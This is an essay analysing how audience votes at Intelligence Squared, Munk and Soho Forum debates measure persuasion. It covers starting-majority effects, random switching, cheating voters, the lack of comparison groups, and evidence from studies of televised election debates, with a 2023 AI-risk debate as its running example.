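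This explanation assumes that both sides' voters are about equally easy to persuade. In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), the economist Alex Tabarrok doubted that it explained why underdogs gained in an American debate series. He argued that if it worked generally, opinion on everything would drift towards an even split, but people come to agree that the moon is not made of blue cheese. His objection is weaker for a single evening, because a debate gives an unpopular view half of the speaking time, which it rarely gets elsewhere. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate*, Robin Hanson, who had collected the data, guessed that this equal treatment makes the two positions seem closer in plausibility.

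Tabarrok preferred another explanation, that many people who call themselves undecided are lying. He found it hard to believe that 30 per cent of an audience had no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and that most of them formed one that night. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that undecided voters could also help the underdog if they chose sides at random. If an audience starts with 60 people for a motion, 20 against and 20 undecided, and the undecided split evenly, the totals become 70 and 30. The minority's share of the decided vote grows from 25 to 30 per cent, although nobody has left the majority. Neither explanation fits the AI debate well, because its voters had to choose for or against both times.

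### Debates that recorded each voter's switch

Since 2012 Intelligence Squared has published how many voters moved between For, Against and undecided, so readers can check who persuaded whom. Dylan O'Connell did this in *Winning a Debate*, using results from 88 debates. Intelligence Squared gives the win to the side whose share of the audience grows by more percentage points. O'Connell compared this with a stricter measure, under which a side wins only if it converts a larger share of its opponents and a larger share of the undecided than the other side does. The two measures gave opposite winners in six debates.

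| Debate | For and Against at the start (%) | Change in each (points) | Official winner | Winner by share converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe spaces, 2018 | 57 and 25 | −1 and +10 | Against | For |
| Net neutrality, 2018 | 60 and 23 | 0 and +8 | Against | For |
| Assisted suicide, 2014 | 63 and 11 | +4 and +11 | Against | For |
| Breaking up big banks, 2013 | 35 and 19 | +13 and +20 | Against | For |
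| Pentagon budget, 2013 | 20 and 58 | +9 and +8 | For | Against |
| Republicans and the centre, 2013 | 63 and 14 | +2 and +14 | Against | For |

In all six debates, the official winner had started with fewer supporters. At the debate on safe spaces, the For side converted 44 per cent of its opponents and 39 per cent of the undecided. The Against side converted 26 per cent of its opponents and 33 per cent of the undecided, but it had more than twice as many opponents to convert, and it won by a wide margin.

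The AI motion started with 67 per cent support, and O'Connell's data suggest that such a high starting share puts For at a disadvantage. Against won six of the seven debates in which For began with at least 60 per cent. In three of those six, For had converted larger shares of both groups. But seven debates is a very small sample. If each side had an even chance in every debate, Against would still win six or more of the seven about 6 per cent of the time.

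O'Connell also tested the 11 debates in which For started with 55 per cent or more, and found that For gained less than in the other debates, by more than chance would easily explain (a p-value of 0.42 per cent). He warned against reading much into this, because he had chosen the cut-off after looking at the data, and those debates may have differed in other ways, such as the number of undecided voters. He saw no similar pattern when Against started far ahead, which counts against the larger-pool explanation because it should apply to both sides. In most debates, each side started with between 20 and 50 per cent, and the official rule looked reasonably fair in that range.

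Judging debates by the share converted has the opposite problem, since a side that starts with at least half the audience nearly always wins. Careless voting may be part of the reason. Suppose that for every 100 people in the AI audience, five had switched from Con to Pro and five from Pro to Con, more or less at random. Pro would have gained 15 per cent of the Con voters and Con only 7 per cent of the Pro voters, so Pro would have looked twice as persuasive even though it had persuaded no one.

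The AI swing was small compared with a larger set of results from the same series. In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) analysed 119 debates and found that opinion moved towards the winner by an average of 10.3 points, excluding undecided voters. The median was 15.3 points for science and technology and 7.6 for politics. Drutman suggested this was because audiences know least about science and technology and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. Popular positions tended to lose support, especially on science and technology, but on politics and economics they were about as likely to gain support as to lose it.

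An AI debate might therefore have moved its audience by 15 points, but this one moved it by three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because undecided voters who pick a side can change the totals without anyone giving up an opinion. The Munk series' median swing of six points, twice that of the AI debate, is a better comparison.

Overcoming Bias also reported that, across 27 debates, the less popular side almost always gained. Drutman's 119 debates go back to the start of the same series and presumably include those 27, so the report is not independent support for his finding.

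### Starting majorities in the Munk series

Starting figures are available for 11 Munk Debates, a third of the scored debates, which is enough for a rough check.

| Debate | Side ahead at the start | Its share (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican president, 2008 | Con | 71 | −17 |
| Climate change, 2009 | Pro | 61 | −8 |
| Men are obsolete, 2013 | Con | 84 | −28 |
| State surveillance, 2014 | Con | 59 | about 0 |
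| Donald Trump, 2016 | Con | 83 | −3 |
| Political correctness, 2018 | Con | 64 | +6 |
| Populism, 2018 | Con | 72 | 0 |
| Capitalism, 2019 | Con | 53 | +2 |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | Pro | about 65 | −16 |
| Mainstream media, 2022 | Con | 52 | −19 |
| AI, 2023 | Pro | 67 | −3 |

The 2008 figures come from Munk Debates' *Global Security Debate* (2008). The 2009 figures come from *Munk Debate on Climate Change*, on the website of Bjørn Lomborg, who spoke for the winning side. Convivium, a Canadian magazine, reported the 2019 vote. The 2022 figure for Russia and Ukraine combines Eichenbaum's report of the first vote with the official swing.

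The surveillance debate's result is harder to interpret because about a fifth of the audience started out undecided. Munk Debates' *State Surveillance Debate* gives the vote as 32% Pro and 47% Con before the debate, and 41% Pro and 59% Con after. Both sides gained, but Con's share of people with an opinion barely changed. The results page lists Pro as the winner with a nine-point swing, although Con gained 12 points. Radio4All, a site for sharing radio programmes, reported that Con won by 13 points, which fits the series' rule better.

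The side that started ahead lost ground in seven of the 11 debates, gained in two and stayed about the same in two. If gains and losses were equally likely, it would lose ground in at least seven of the other nine about 9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the side that starts behind has an advantage. Figures may also be easier to find for debates with dramatic results, which could skew the sample.

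A side's starting share does little to predict the size of the swing, however. If people on both sides always switched at the same rate, the largest majorities would lose the most. Yet Trump's opponents started with 83 per cent and lost three points, while the defenders of mainstream media started with 52 per cent and lost 19 points. A majority has more people who can switch away, which could easily account for a three-point fall from 67 per cent, but something else must explain the biggest swings.

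### What large swings are good for

The media debate is the best evidence that these votes can show a real difference between the two sides. If the same share of each side had switched, the Con side could have fallen from 52 per cent to no lower than 48, even if everyone had switched. It fell to 33 per cent, so it must have lost at least 37 per cent of its voters, a much larger share than it won from its opponents. At the 2013 debate on men, equal switching could explain the result, but only if 41 per cent of each side had changed their minds.

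Measuring change is also fairer than counting only the final vote. O'Connell found that the side with more support before a debate usually still had more afterwards, so a final count would mostly reward teams for the audience they happened to get.

Even a large swing may reflect little change of opinion on the issue being debated. In *Debate Results*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan describes losing an Intelligence Squared debate on immigration in which his side lost four points and the other side gained 28. He had feared that New Yorkers would first vote according to whether they considered themselves pro-immigration, and he thought they noticed how radical the motion was only during the debate. On this account, many of them learned what the motion said and may not have changed their minds about immigration. Byrnes's criticisms suggest that the AI motion was vague enough for something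 similar to happen.

After winning a debate vote in 2020, Caplan also called the standard voting mechanism "deeply flawed" on Econlib, partly because a debater whose position nobody holds at the start cannot lose. He suspected that the best way to gain votes is to make an appealing point that the audience has rarely heard and can understand immediately, whether or not it is a good argument.

Voters can also cheat by voting against their own side before the debate and for it afterwards. Gene Epstein, who runs the Soho Forum debates in New York, admits this in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. He thinks that such voters mostly cancel out, but partly because of them he treats any margin under five points as a tie, which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates. His software also accepts votes only from people who vote both times. The AI debate's three-point swing would fall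 under his five-point limit, but the gap between the two sides changed by six points, which is over it.

### Confidence and the choice of audience

A yes-or-no ballot doesn't measure how far a voter's view moves. Someone who goes from 51 to 49 per cent sure of the motion counts as having switched, while someone who goes from 95 to 55 per cent counts as unchanged. Robert Rosenkranz, the founder of Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that he often met people who had voted the same way twice but were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. Another Econlib reader proposed asking voters for a percentage before and after the debate. For the AI debate, the organisers could have asked for the probability that AI will destroy civilisation by a given date, which would also have made the motion clearer.

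People who choose to attend a debate can also differ widely from the public. Shortly before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, an audience at Gresham College in London supported remaining by 71 per cent to 17. After a debate, the audience supported remaining by 71 to 19, but the country then voted to leave.

The choice of audience can affect the swing as well as the starting point. *The Kellogg Debates* (Finkel, 2011) reports that after students and professors debated American aid at Northwestern University's business school, the share of students polled who thought it did more harm than good rose from a third to two-thirds. A Munk Debate on nearly the same motion in 2009 produced a swing of two points. The speakers were different too, so it is hard to know how much of the gap was due to the audience. But anyone who had seen only one of these votes could have drawn the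 wrong conclusion about how easily opinion on foreign aid changes.

### Comparison groups and later follow-up

The organisers had no group of similar people who voted twice without hearing the debate. Some voters might have changed their answers anyway, after thinking about the question a little longer or talking to the person in the next seat. A vote on the same night, or by email soon after, also can't show whether a change lasted.

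In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice*, a study of election debates, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, with 253,000 observations in all. Each day before an election, interviewers asked new people how they meant to vote, then asked the same people after the election how they had voted. The share whose two answers matched rose from 71 per cent by 17 percentage points over the last 60 days before the election, as people made up their minds.

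Le Pennec and Pons then looked at 56 televised debates in 31 of these elections. If debates help people decide, the share of matching answers should jump among those interviewed just after one. Because the debates took place at different times before polling day, they could separate the effect of a debate from the ordinary drift of a campaign. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that drift can look like the effect of a debate. Their measure also avoids the problem of cancelled switches, since a debate that moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions would still have changed how many answers matched.

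They found no significant effect, even among people who said they had watched. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than half a percentage point on the share of matching answers. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which 145 people reacted strongly right after watching the last US presidential debate of 2004. Because their own surveys showed no effect one to three days after a debate, they suggest that such effects fade quickly. Some of the AI debate's audience could likewise have voted Con and gone back to their old opinion by the following week.

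The AI debate may still have persuaded some people. Voters in a national election have usually heard a lot about the candidates, and many are loyal to a party. Far fewer people had a settled view of AI risk in June 2023. Le Pennec and Pons cite experiments in poorer democracies, where voters had little political information and debates had substantial effects. An audience hearing the arguments about AI for the first time might be more like those voters, although people who buy tickets to such a debate have probably read something about the subject.

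Researchers surveyed several thousand Canadians for the Leaders' Debates Commission, a public body, in waves around the 2019 federal election debates and compared viewers with non-viewers. They found no sign that the debates had taught people when and how to vote. Having a comparison group is better than having none, but people who choose to watch a debate may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their answers.

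Munk Debates could get a fairer comparison group without turning anyone away. It could ask every ticket-holder to vote a week before the debate, then ask a randomly chosen half to vote again on arrival and the other half on the way out. Any difference between the two halves' second votes, beyond what chance would produce, would be the effect of the evening. Another vote a month later would show how much of that effect had lasted.

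A three-point effect would still be hard to detect. If about 10 per cent of people in each half changed sides, the organisers would need roughly 1,700 voters in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That comes to about 3,400 people, more than the roughly 3,000 who attended the 2018 debate in the same hall.
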